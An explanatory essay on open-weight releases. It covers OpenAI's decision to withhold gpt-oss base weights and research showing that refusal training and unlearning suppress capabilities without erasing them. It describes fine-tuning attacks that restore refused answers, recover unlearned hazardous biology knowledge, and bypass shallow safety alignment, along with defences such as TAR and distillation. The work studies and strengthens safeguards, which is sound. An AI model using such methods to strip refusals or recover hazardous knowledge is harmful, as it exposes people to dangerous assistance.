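Keeping the base model back takes almost no planning, unlike a removable module, which has to be planned before pretraining starts, because the developer only has to publish the post-trained version. OpenAI did this in August 2025 with gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. The public can't download the base weights, but the published weights are a later version of them and retain nearly everything the model learned in pretraining.

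### What a base model does that an assistant doesn't

A base model continues the text it is given. It can complete a half-written news report, but if given a question, it may either answer or add more questions, as if writing an exam paper. It has no fixed style of response. Some researchers value base models for their more varied output, according to VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b* (2025).

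This makes a base model awkward to use as a chatbot. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small base model from Alibaba, produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts because it couldn't interpret the markers that chat software puts around each message. It did respond to plain text. On introspective questions, the word "experience" appeared in 15% of its answers, compared with 35% for the assistant version, and "philosophy" went from under 9%, the level of noise, to 34%. Some of that gap may come from the prompts, which were formatted differently for each model.

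### Why developers keep it back

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) doesn't mention a base checkpoint or explain why OpenAI left one out. The reasons below are inferences made by commentators or drawn from what companies have written about related decisions.

Safety is the obvious reason to keep the base model back. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass refusals. A company with that worry has little reason to publish a version that never learned to refuse. Meta comes closer to stating this motive. Its PyTorch team writes in *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) that Muse Spark Open received extra safety post-training to make it harder to misuse without the guardrails of a hosted product. A base model would not have had that training.

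The safety benefit of keeping the base model back is probably small. It only stops people who can get useful answers out of a base model but can't remove an assistant's refusals or download a copy with the refusals already removed. There can't be many such people, since a base model takes more skill to use than an assistant.

Developers may also keep a base model back to protect against copying, since rivals could use it as a starting point for their own post-training. Alderson points out in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that even distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a stronger one's outputs, depends on having a strong base model. Muse Spark Open has the same base model as Muse Spark 1.3, so publishing that base model would give competitors the starting point of a later Meta product. This motive looks weaker for gpt-oss, because OpenAI chose the Apache 2.0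 licence, which lets competitors adapt and sell the models.

There may be a legal motive too. In Interconnects' *gpt-oss*, a newsletter post from the day of the release, Nathan Lambert writes that base models are potentially more revealing than assistants, and that American companies can't un-release a model while they face open lawsuits over matters such as copyright. A base model readily continues any text, which makes it easy to find out which books it has memorised.

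OpenAI may have kept the base model back for product reasons alone. It trained gpt-oss to use its harmony chat format, browse the web, use a Python tool and reason at three levels of effort. A base model would do none of this reliably. Lambert thinks the release was aimed at businesses that wanted to try an open model, and a business that downloaded the base version by mistake would think the product was broken.

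### What the download still contains

Post-training starts from the base model's weights and adjusts them, so for each parameter:

released weight = base weight + change made by post-training

The gpt-oss models are complete, unlike a speech model released without its voice encoder. Anyone who downloads the larger one gets all 116.8 billion parameters, which took 2.1 million H100-hours to train. Keeping the base model back therefore mostly suppresses capabilities rather than withholding weights.

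How much post-training changes the weights depends on the number of updates, the size of each one, how many parameters it may alter, and whether successive updates push in the same direction. With the training methods most laboratories use, one update moves a parameter by at most roughly the learning rate. Suppose post-training makes 10,000 updates at a learning rate of 0.000001. A parameter would move by about 0.01 if every update pushed it the same way, but by only about 0.0001 if the directions were random, because random steps mostly cancel and their typical total grows with the square root of their number. For a weight of 0.02, those are changes of 50% and 0.5%. Many developers also penalise a model for moving too far from its starting predictions, which keeps the change smaller.

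A small change to the weights can still alter behaviour a great deal, as refusal training does. The size of the change is therefore a better guide to how much of the base model remains than to how differently the assistant acts. Outsiders can't calculate it for gpt-oss because they have only the post-trained weights.

Rounding makes it even harder to recover the base weights exactly. OpenAI post-trained gpt-oss with most of its weights stored at 4.25 bits each, which is why the larger model fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip. Storing a number in so few bits discards detail, so even someone who knew the post-training change could not subtract it to get the original base weights. OpenAI did therefore withhold the exact base weights, though the capabilities they encoded largely remain in the released model.

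### Whether long reinforcement learning changes the answer

The argument is easiest to accept when post-training is brief, but post-training now often includes a long period of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. OpenAI describes a "high-compute RL stage" for gpt-oss. Thinking Machines used more than 30 million attempts to train Inkling, and the model's reasoning scores were still rising steadily at the end.

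Most of the evidence suggests that a model gains the bulk of its abilities before reinforcement learning, so the base model probably shares much of the assistant's capability. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that when experimenters supply just the first two tokens of an answer, a base model can score nearly as well as its counterpart that went through reinforcement learning. The experimenters traced the effect to associations in the training data and could remove it by changing those associations. The base models could evidently reason already but seldom began their answers in a way that led to reasoning.

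*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite direction, by examining whether post-training can supply skills that pretraining left weak. Fine-tuning the whole model failed to do so unless it lasted about as long as pretraining, which made it effectively more pretraining. In the study's 8-billion-parameter models, even the simplest two-hop reasoning, where a model combines two facts without writing down the intermediate step, began to appear only after a trillion tokens. According to the study, reinforcement learning mostly sharpens reasoning the base model already has, although prolonged reinforcement learning can extend it.

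That exception matters for a developer who hopes to keep capabilities from the public. Any skill that long reinforcement learning adds is in the published weights and absent from the base model, so the public gets the more capable model. The base model's only advantage is whatever the assistant lost in training, perhaps some variety in its prose or some accuracy in predicting ordinary web pages. After a very long run, these might be hard to restore, but safety teams rarely worry about them.

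### What an outside researcher recovered from gpt-oss

Within two weeks of gpt-oss-20b's release, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, restored base-like behaviour to the model by training about 0.3% of its parameters. The resulting model continues ordinary text and no longer reasons step by step by default. According to VentureBeat, it also gives instructions that OpenAI's version refuses, and reproduced passages from three of the six books Morris tried.

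Other people on X objected that Morris had made a new model that imitates a base model, rather than recovering the original. Morris partly agreed, explaining that the work had recovered the base model's "distribution with some error" and not its weights. A model's distribution is the set of probabilities it gives to possible next tokens, and different weights can produce nearly the same distribution.

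Even this narrower claim is hard to check. Measuring the error requires the original, which only OpenAI has. Almost any assistant would write more like a web page after training on web pages, whether or not its predictions matched those of the model it came from. The new model also kept traces of its post-training. It sometimes behaved like a polite chatbot when a prompt resembled a conversation, and it could still reason in OpenAI's chat format, with some loss of quality. (The first of these is weak evidence, since a true base model may have read enough chat transcripts to continue one convincingly.)

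The objection means that researchers shouldn't treat the new model as the "before" in a study of what OpenAI's post-training changed, because any difference might come from Morris's training instead. Testing the new model also can't establish what the real base model would have written in response to a particular prompt.

The conclusions about suppression still hold. Such a small adjustment is very unlikely to have taught the model long passages from particular books, so the released weights must already have contained them. Six books is a small sample, but one clear success is enough to show this. And someone who wants an answer that gpt-oss refuses to give doesn't need the weights to match OpenAI's base model.

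The result is much less informative about dangerous knowledge. OpenAI filtered harmful content from the pretraining data, especially on biosecurity, and removing refusals can't expose knowledge that a model never learned. OpenAI also fine-tuned the larger model adversarially before release and concluded that it stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. If both measures worked as intended, withholding the base model added very little protection.

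### Which open releases include a base model

| Release | Parameters | Base model published? |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, August 2025) | 21 billion and 117 billion | No |
| Trinity Large (Arcee, early 2026) | 400 billion | Yes |
| Inkling and Inkling-Small (Thinking Machines, 2026) | 975 billion and 276 billion | None listed |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta, October 2026) | 816 billion | None announced |
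| Qwen3 8B (Alibaba, 2025) | 8 billion | Yes |
| OLMo 3 7B (Allen Institute for AI) | 7 billion | Yes, with checkpoints from later stages |
| Apertus 1.5 8B (Swiss AI Initiative, 2026) | 8 billion | Yes, with checkpoints from later stages |

A model's size doesn't determine whether its developer releases the base model. Arcee, an American company, pretrained Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens, and its *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives benchmark results for both the base model and the post-trained preview. Neither Thinking Machines nor Meta gave a reason in its launch announcement for leaving out a base model. The four Inkling checkpoints on Hugging Face are two sizes of the post-trained model, each at two levels of numerical precision.

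The word "base" can be misleading in descriptions of a release. Thinking Machines calls Inkling a good "open-weights base for customization", meaning the post-trained model. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open AI releases are, lists gpt-oss's base model weights as available for download, but the link leads to the same files as the entry for the finished assistant. The index's rules make the two entries match when the distinction between base and assistant doesn't apply. It does apply to gpt-oss, so a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had published both.

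### What researchers lose

Most research on open models doesn't need a base model. CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research* reviewed published studies and found that most of the ones that fine-tuned a model or examined its internals required access to weights. The post-trained model's weights are enough for many of these purposes. Lambert doubts that gpt-oss would have suited researchers even if its base models had been released, because researchers find dense models with 1 to 7 billion parameters most useful.

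Withholding the base model most affects researchers who study post-training. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares six base models with their post-trained versions to see how post-training changes the way a model uses what it represents internally. For three of them, the developers had published a checkpoint after each stage, so the researchers could see when a change appeared. OLMo 3 was especially useful because two different assistants start from the same base model, and a third version was made by applying reinforcement learning directly to that base. Nobody outside OpenAI can make these comparisons for gpt-oss, because its base model was not released.

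The same gap makes it harder to judge a developer's safety measures. If an open model does badly on questions about hazardous biology, the cause could be filtered pretraining data or post-training that taught the model to hide what it knows, which would be much easier to undo. An outside tester with access to the base model could ask it the same questions in a suitable format. A high score would show that the model had the knowledge before post-training, while a low score would be evidence that the filter worked. OpenAI filtered its data and also trained gpt-oss to refuse, so without the base model outsiders have a harder time telling how much each measure contributed.

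## Why capabilities suppressed by fine-tuning remain in the weights

Outsiders restored base-like behaviour to gpt-oss-20b and image output to Chameleon by training less than 1% of each model's parameters. Such small changes can only work if most of the capability survived the training that suppressed it. The arithmetic of refusal training gives a reason to expect this, and researchers who have studied the internals of fine-tuned models have mostly found it to be true.

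### What refusal training rewards

In the simplest kind of refusal training, a developer pairs a harmful request with a refusal and adjusts the weights to make that refusal more probable. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the refusal, so a model whose weights no longer encode how to make a nerve agent gets the same loss as one whose weights still do, provided both refuse with the same probability.

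To see what this does to a model, treat the refusal as one of several possible outputs. The model gives each output a score. If z is the refusal's score and S is the sum of exp(score) over all the outputs, then:

p = exp(z) ÷ S

loss = −log p = log S − z

Differentiating the loss gives a gradient for each score:

- for the refusal: exp(z) ÷ S − 1 = p − 1
- for another output with probability q: q

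Training moves each score against its gradient. It raises the refusal's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the refusal's probability, and lowers every other output's score in proportion to that output's probability. The other probabilities add up to 1 − p, so all of these changes shrink as the model learns to refuse.

| Probability of refusing | Loss | Push on the refusal's score |
|---|---|---|
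| 1% | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 99.9% | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |

The gradient for a weight deeper in the network is a sum of these score gradients, each multiplied by how strongly that weight affects the score. Once the model refuses 99.9% of the time, the push on the weights that hold its chemistry has therefore almost disappeared too, whatever those weights still contain. (Common optimisers rescale small gradients, so real updates shrink less neatly than the table suggests.)

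Increasing the probability of a refusal from 1% to 99% requires raising its score by about 9.2 relative to the scores of other responses. A model could do this by recognising dangerous requests and adding 9.2 to the refusal's score, without changing how it would otherwise have answered.

Preference training also lowers the probability of a harmful answer, but the push against that answer weakens as the model comes to favour the preferred one. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common version, the developer supplies a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt. The loss is −log σ(m), where m measures how much more the model favours the preferred answer than it did at the start, and σ(m) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m)). The gradient is proportional to 1 − σ(m), which falls from 0.5 when m is 0 to 0.01 when m is 4.6.

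Fine-tuning also starts from the pretrained weights and changes them in small steps. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) reports that the learning rate in fine-tuning is often 10 to 1,000 times lower than the average in pretraining.

Refusal training might still erase some capabilities, because changing weights for one purpose can damage what they did before. But erasure would be a side effect, which a developer who wants a useful model tries to avoid.

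### A wrapper around an old ability

Jain and colleagues studied what happens to an old ability when fine-tuning teaches a new one. They used small models whose abilities they had chosen. One model learned to count letters in a string, mostly the letter "a". They then fine-tuned it to count "b", using strings in which "b" always appeared one more time than "a".

The model could have learned to count "b" properly. When it had had little practice with "b" in pretraining, it instead went on counting "a" and added one:

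new answer = g(old answer), where g(n) = n + 1

Jain and colleagues call g a wrapper, a small transformation on top of an ability that still works. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the original counting and damaged performance on the new task. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's hidden states, could still read the number of "a"s from the fine-tuned model.

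The strings in this experiment offered an easy shortcut, which made a wrapper more likely. In a related test with a higher learning rate and data without the shortcut, fine-tuning changed how the model processed its input. So the experiment shows that fine-tuning can leave an old ability intact and tends to do so at the low learning rates developers usually choose.

Jain and colleagues also tested language models that write children's stories. The models had learned in pretraining to include a plot twist, and fine-tuning then taught them to stop. Two of the six fine-tuned versions wrote twists in only 12% of their stories, the same share as a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining. The researchers then trained all of them to write twists.

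| Training steps | Suppressed model 1 | Suppressed model 2 | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 44% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% | 81% |

Before retraining, nobody could have told the suppressed models from the control by counting twists. After 300 steps, the suppressed models had recovered most of the ability, while the control had gained less than half of it. Almost every percentage in the full results is a multiple of one sixteenth, so each probably comes from only about 16 stories, and the individual figures deserve little weight. The general pattern is more reliable, because the training loss also fell much faster in the fine-tuned models than in the controls.

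### Toxic language that training bypassed

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, traced a suppressed behaviour to particular weights in GPT2-medium, a small language model that readily produces insults and obscenities. They trained a probe to recognise toxic text from the model's hidden states, then searched the MLPs for vectors that pointed in the same direction as the probe. Each vector is a list of weights that an MLP adds to the hidden state when a particular neuron is active. One of the vectors they found promoted swear words, and another promoted words such as "idiots" and "stupid".

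The researchers next applied DPO with pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic language, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity rising from 21.7 to 23.3.

But the toxic vectors were still there, almost unchanged. Lee and colleagues compared each set of parameters before and after training and found a cosine similarity above 0.99, so the two versions pointed in almost the same direction. The toxic vectors became active less often because many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in the hidden states, which then triggered these vectors less strongly.

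The researchers then made a small edit to the model, without retraining it, and the toxicity score went back up to 0.458. This is good evidence that the vectors still worked and that DPO had only bypassed them.

Jain and colleagues found the suppression in a few neurons, while Lee and colleagues found it spread thinly across the network. Lee and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because preference training commonly penalizes drifting from the original model, which discourages large changes to any one weight. This penalty is uncommon in ordinary fine-tuning. The old ability remained in both cases, so a developer can't assume that a safeguard is durable just because it involves every layer.

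GPT-2 was a small model from 2019, and its tendency to swear is very different from expert knowledge of pathogens. Current models also go through far more post-training, so their weights probably change more than GPT-2's did. The mechanism is still informative because it shows how a behaviour can fall by half while the weights that produce it barely change.

### The first few words of an answer

Safety training can also change only how a model begins its answer to a harmful request, leaving its predictions for the rest of a harmful answer mostly unchanged. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the base and safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer. They measured how much the two versions' predictions differed at each token of the answer. The difference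 was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

A harmful answer requires both a compliant opening and a harmful continuation:

P(harmful answer) = P(opening) × P(rest, given the opening)

Suppose training reduces the first factor from 0.5 to 0.0001 and leaves the second at 0.8. The product falls from 0.4 to 0.00008, so someone who tests the model with ordinary requests will almost never see a harmful answer. But the knowledge behind the second factor hasn't changed.

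Base models can continue a refusal once it has begun because their training data contains many refusals. The Llama base model responded harmfully to 68.6% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues made its answers start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1% without any safety training. The same words reduced Gemma's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. A developer can therefore make a model look safe by teaching it little more than an opening phrase.

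The gradient argument explains why training tends to stop there. Suppose the base model gives the first word of a refusal a 2% probability and each later word a 97% probability, given the words before it. The push is then 0.98 on the first word and 0.03 on each later word. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves a general version of this result under the assumption that a model tends to continue as it began. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) makes a related argument for supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and DPO.

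Qi and colleagues add that the training data rarely includes refusals that begin partway through a harmful answer, because human writers don't usually explain half of a dangerous procedure and then refuse to continue. In reinforcement learning, the model gets feedback only on answers it produces, so once it reliably opens with a refusal, it gets almost no feedback on what it would have written otherwise.

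Newer work shows that developers can extend the suppression further into an answer. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on artificial examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. When they started the model 40 tokens into a harmful answer, it produced harmful content in 4.5% of cases, compared with 57.0% before this training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a version of DPO that trains in stages suppressed unsafe answers between tokens 20 and 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO, averaged over three models.

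*ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that writes an assessment of the conversation before making a decision. Safety training changed the model's predictions throughout the assessment, most of all near the decision. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signs of recognising harm grow clearer further into a harmful answer, though they appear mainly at the markers that open an assistant's turn. A model may therefore detect that its answer is harmful and continue anyway.

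The finding that safety training is only a few tokens deep applies to common training methods, and other methods can produce a different result. *ShallowDefend* still treats the finding as true of current models in general, though the exact pattern in Llama 2 may not carry over to a model that reasons for thousands of tokens before answering.

The depth of the suppression matters less for open weights than for a hosted model. Deeper suppression makes harmful answers harder to get through clever prompting, but it is still a change in what the model outputs. Qi and colleagues' improved model remained vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning, although it was often somewhat more resistant than the original.

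### Unlearning has a different objective

Unlearning is a harder case for this argument, because developers use it to try to remove knowledge. Some of its losses also behave differently from the refusal loss. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by minimising log q, where q is the probability of the hazardous answer. The gradient with respect to that answer's score is 1 − q, which approaches 1 as q approaches zero. The push therefore gets stronger as the answer becomes less likely, and the loss has no minimum at which training would stop.

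Gradient ascent used alone can severely damage the model. Developers therefore add a second term to the training objective that rewards good predictions on the material they want to keep, and they choose how to weight the two terms. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning, lists catastrophic damage to general ability as a known risk of gradient ascent and related methods.

Gradient ascent changes the weights based on the model's output. It can make an answer improbable by removing the underlying knowledge or by blocking the answer in a late layer, and blocking usually does less damage to the model's other capabilities. RMU, which scrambles a model's internal states, may also leave the knowledge intact. To scramble its states only on hazardous text, the model has to detect that text, so it may have learned only to add noise when it does.

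Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, compared unlearning with refusal training. They examined three versions of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model: one treated with RMU, one treated with NPO (a more controlled relative of gradient ascent), and one trained with DPO to refuse questions on the same hazardous subjects. For biology, they used the WMDP questions and took as the answer whichever of the four options the model assigned the highest probability, so a refusal couldn't hide the model's knowledge.

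The researchers then trained each version briefly on text that didn't contain the answers. In the table, the share recovered is how much of the original drop in biology performance this training reversed.

| Version | Hazardous biology | After brief training | Share recovered | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4% | | | 58.1% |
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% | 57.1% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% | 52.1% |
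| DPO refusals | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% | 49.7% |

All three versions scored only a little above the 25% expected from guessing. Training them on text that couldn't have taught them the answers restored much of what they had lost, and more of the same training restored all of it. RMU did worse than refusal training on this test, even though it was designed to remove the knowledge.

RMU looked like the most thorough method in a different test, in which Łucki and colleagues tried to read the answers from the models' middle layers. Their accuracy was at best 31.8% for RMU, 38.6% for NPO and 48.2% for DPO. But failing to find knowledge in a model's internal states is weak evidence that the weights don't contain it, because the noise that hides it from users can also hide it from testers.

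NPO resisted recovery better than the other two methods, and Łucki and colleagues see signs that it removed knowledge more deeply. It also lowered the model's general-knowledge score by six points, so some of its resistance may reflect broader damage to the model. However, the DPO version lost even more general knowledge, and its suppressed knowledge was easier to recover.

### Teaching back some facts to look for others

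Retraining experiments are easy to misread because a model that answers questions about a virus after training on virology may have recovered suppressed knowledge or learned the answers from the new training. Measuring how quickly the model improves helps distinguish the two, but testers need to know how quickly a model without the knowledge would have learned.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this problem by training on some of the facts and testing others:

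1. Collect facts that a model knows and that reveal nothing about one another, such as the years in which various events happened.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Train the model again on some of the facts.
4. Ask it about the rest.

Suppose a model is retrained on the dates of some events, and its answers about other, unrelated events also improve. The date of a battle doesn't reveal when the World Health Organization was founded, so that information must already have been in the model's weights. The retraining has undone a general suppression of such facts.

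Deeb and Roger give a strict definition of what complete removal would mean. Let Y be the true answer to a question and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the answer if and only if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, a model that had really lost this fact would have ended up with no predictable difference in its weights. Nobody can check this directly for a large model, so the test estimates it from the accuracy on untaught facts.

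In the main experiments, they applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, then retrained on 628 facts and tested 157 others. They report a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method, as long as the unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. The datasets included historical dates, academic questions and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. Retraining still recovered much of the knowledge about dates even after RMU was applied so strongly that accuracy on the material it was meant to keep fell to 25%.

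They got a different result for knowledge the model had learned in fine-tuning. They taught it made-up birth years for made-up people, then used the same three methods to remove that information. RMU again left most of it recoverable, but the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient ascent combined with a retention term and for training on wrong answers. Guessing among four options would produce a recovery rate of at least 25% even after complete erasure, so these two methods may have removed most of the birth years.

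Fine-tuning seems to store new facts in a way that later fine-tuning can undo, which fits Jain and colleagues' evidence that it makes shallow changes. Many tests of unlearning methods use invented facts that researchers have just taught the model through fine-tuning, so a method can pass such a test and still fail to remove chemistry that a model learned from thousands of documents in pretraining.

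Although the relearning test can show that knowledge remains, a negative result doesn't prove that it is gone. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, recovering some facts might not recover the others. Deeb and Roger tried to create such a case by training a model to hide certain people's birth years while still giving other people's. Its accuracy on the hidden years was 35%, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83%. The test detected the hidden knowledge in this case, but they caution that more natural kinds of hiding may behave differently.

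### Whether the 2024 findings still hold

Most of these experiments used older models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but evidence from newer models supports the main conclusion about unlearning. For example, Jin and colleagues' RMU-treated version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B regained most of the score it had lost on hazardous biology during ordinary post-training that wasn't meant to recover the knowledge.

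The *International AI Safety Report*'s *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning. It describes filtering the pretraining data as more robust, but safeguards for open-weight models as immature overall.

*Erase or Hide?* (2025) tries to make unlearning erase knowledge rather than hide it, by adding a training penalty meant to stop the model from forming neurons that merely suppress the answer. With a very small penalty, the model remained highly vulnerable to attempts to recover the knowledge. A penalty 10 to 100 times larger made it more robust, but at the upper end of that range the model began to lose knowledge it was supposed to keep.

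*K-Bench* observes that research on methods that change the weights still generally assumes that a model's answers to test questions reveal what knowledge is left. Łucki and colleagues' results contradict that assumption. *K-Bench* also covers methods that leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model runs, such as by altering its input or internal states. These methods offer little protection in an open-weight release, since a user can run the model without them.

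### When later training does erase something

If knowledge survives because of the old weights, replacing them should remove it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* by distilling one model's output probabilities into a student model.

Researchers trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion tokens of Korean. They trained a second model of the same design on only the English, to show how a model that had never learned Korean would behave. They then trained two student models to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages, starting one from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

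Both students learned to match their teacher almost perfectly. But when the researchers trained them on Korean for 500 steps, the student that had started from the bilingual weights learned it much faster than the one that had started from random weights, which learned about as slowly as the English-only teacher. The researchers found the same pattern in arithmetic, with multiplication and division as the unwanted skill.

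This is probably the clearest evidence that suppressing a capability does not erase it. The two students' outputs were nearly identical, but the one that had started with Korean in its weights still had it. The gradient argument therefore applies even if a developer knows exactly how a model without the knowledge would respond to every prompt. Training an existing model to respond that way would not be enough to remove the knowledge.

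A real developer doesn't have a perfect teacher, so Lee, Foote and colleagues next used models treated with ordinary unlearning methods, including RMU. These models relearned the suppressed knowledge quickly. Students that started from random weights and were trained to copy them resisted relearning much better, in some cases about as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. The student learns from the teacher's outputs, so knowledge that remains in the teacher's weights but doesn't appear in its outputs mostly doesn't reach the student.

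Training a new model from scratch is expensive, however. The researchers therefore tested a cheaper version that partly overwrites the old weights with random numbers and then repairs the damage by distillation:

damaged weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × random number

Setting α to 0 leaves the old weights unchanged, and setting both α and β to 1 removes them entirely. More damage made the model harder to retrain on the unwanted skill, but repairing it took more computation. At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as filtering and retraining, used 60–80% of the computation, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) uses a related method that repeatedly blends a model's weights with random ones.

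The results were weaker on a more realistic model, Gemma-2-2B. On the WMDP questions, the method slowed relearning but reduced general knowledge by about 4.9% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee, Foote and colleagues attribute this to too little training, since the repair used only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's pretraining. That is plausible, but confirming it would require running the repair at full length on a model of this kind.

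Distillation makes most sense for a developer who already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one for release, because applying unlearning to the large model first would add little extra work. Unlike the repairs that users make to downloaded models, distillation has to be done by the developer before publication, and it requires a large amount of ordinary training text.

Distillation can also pass on more than the developer intends. *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains* (2026) reports that a student can acquire a teacher's knowledge of a domain without seeing any data from it, if the distillation includes suitable outside data. In *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025), students in a simple mathematical setting recovered facts held out of their training data, because the teacher's full probabilities carried traces of those facts. A teacher that has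 undergone unlearning should pass on fewer traces, but the developer still has to test the student.

To claim erasure convincingly, a developer would need to show that the treated model relearns the subject about as slowly as a similar model that never learned it, and that teaching it some of the facts does not bring back the others. The first test requires pretraining a second model on filtered data. This is easy with 100 million parameters but very expensive at the size of gpt-oss, and a developer that did it could publish the filtered model instead.

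The second test works only for knowledge that a tester can divide into independent facts. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that it doesn't cover skills such as programming, where practice on one task helps with the next. Finding flaws in software is such a skill, so a developer who claims to have erased it would have to rely on relearning speed, probably measured against a much smaller control model.

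## Attempts to make suppression survive further training

When a developer can't remove a capability by cutting out part of the model, and pretraining again without it would cost too much, they can still try to make its suppression harder to undo. Ordinary refusal training and unlearning only control how a model behaves at release. Newer methods also try to control how it responds to later training, so that harmful fine-tuning fails or takes much longer.

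### What the safeguard has to achieve

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, define the aim formally. Let θ be the released weights and A(θ) the weights after an attacker has fine-tuned them. H is the score on the harmful task and U the score on ordinary tasks. In simplified form:

an attack succeeds if H(A(θ)) > h and U(A(θ)) > u

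the safeguard holds if no attack within the budget succeeds, and U(θ) ≥ U(original model) − r

The developer has to choose all the limits, for example a budget of 500 fine-tuning steps, an h of 35% on a test where guessing scores 25%, and an r of two points. A single successful attack within the budget shows that the safeguard doesn't hold.

The condition on U(A(θ)) excludes attacks that wreck the model. In *TamperBench*, a set of standard tests for tamper resistance, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched without this condition for the most harmful-looking version of Qwen3-8B. The version they found scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, down from 59%. Such a model complies with dangerous requests but probably gives useless answers. The condition may be too generous to the developer, though, because somebody who wants help with a pathogen may not mind if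 the model loses unrelated knowledge, such as history.

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, add that the safeguard should work against harmful data the developer has never seen, and that the model should still learn harmless tasks normally. An open-weight model that could not do so would lose much of its value to people who want to adapt it.

### Simulating attacks during training

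Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called TAR, which rehearses attacks before release:

1. Suppress the capability with an ordinary method. For hazardous knowledge, they pushed the model's hidden states on hazardous text towards random vectors.
2. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
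3. Measure how well the attacked copy resists, and compute how its weights would have to change to resist better.
4. Apply that change to the original model, along with a change that preserves its performance on ordinary text.
5. Discard the copy and repeat, 750 times in the main experiments.

The training minimises:

λ₁ × (average resistance loss of the attacked copies) + λ₂ × (loss on ordinary text)

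The two λs set how much each goal counts. To estimate how the original weights affect an attacked copy, Tamirisa and colleagues treat the attack as adding a fixed amount to each weight, so a change to the original weight changes the attacked weight by the same amount. This avoids tracing back through every step of the attack, as an exact calculation would require.

The choice of resistance loss made a large difference. When the loss rewarded the model for making the attacker's predictions as wrong as possible, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of the attack, which soon recovered. Rewarding high entropy, which means spreading probability evenly over possible next tokens, worked better.

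TAR was tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives average WMDP scores after the attacks and pre-attack scores on MMLU subjects outside each hazardous field.

| Field | Hazardous, no defence | Hazardous, RMU | Hazardous, TAR | Ordinary, no defence | Ordinary, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
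| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

On these figures, TAR was far more durable than the unlearning method RMU, but it lowered ordinary scores by 10.6 points on average. In the biology version, the drop equalled nearly a third of the model's margin over guessing.

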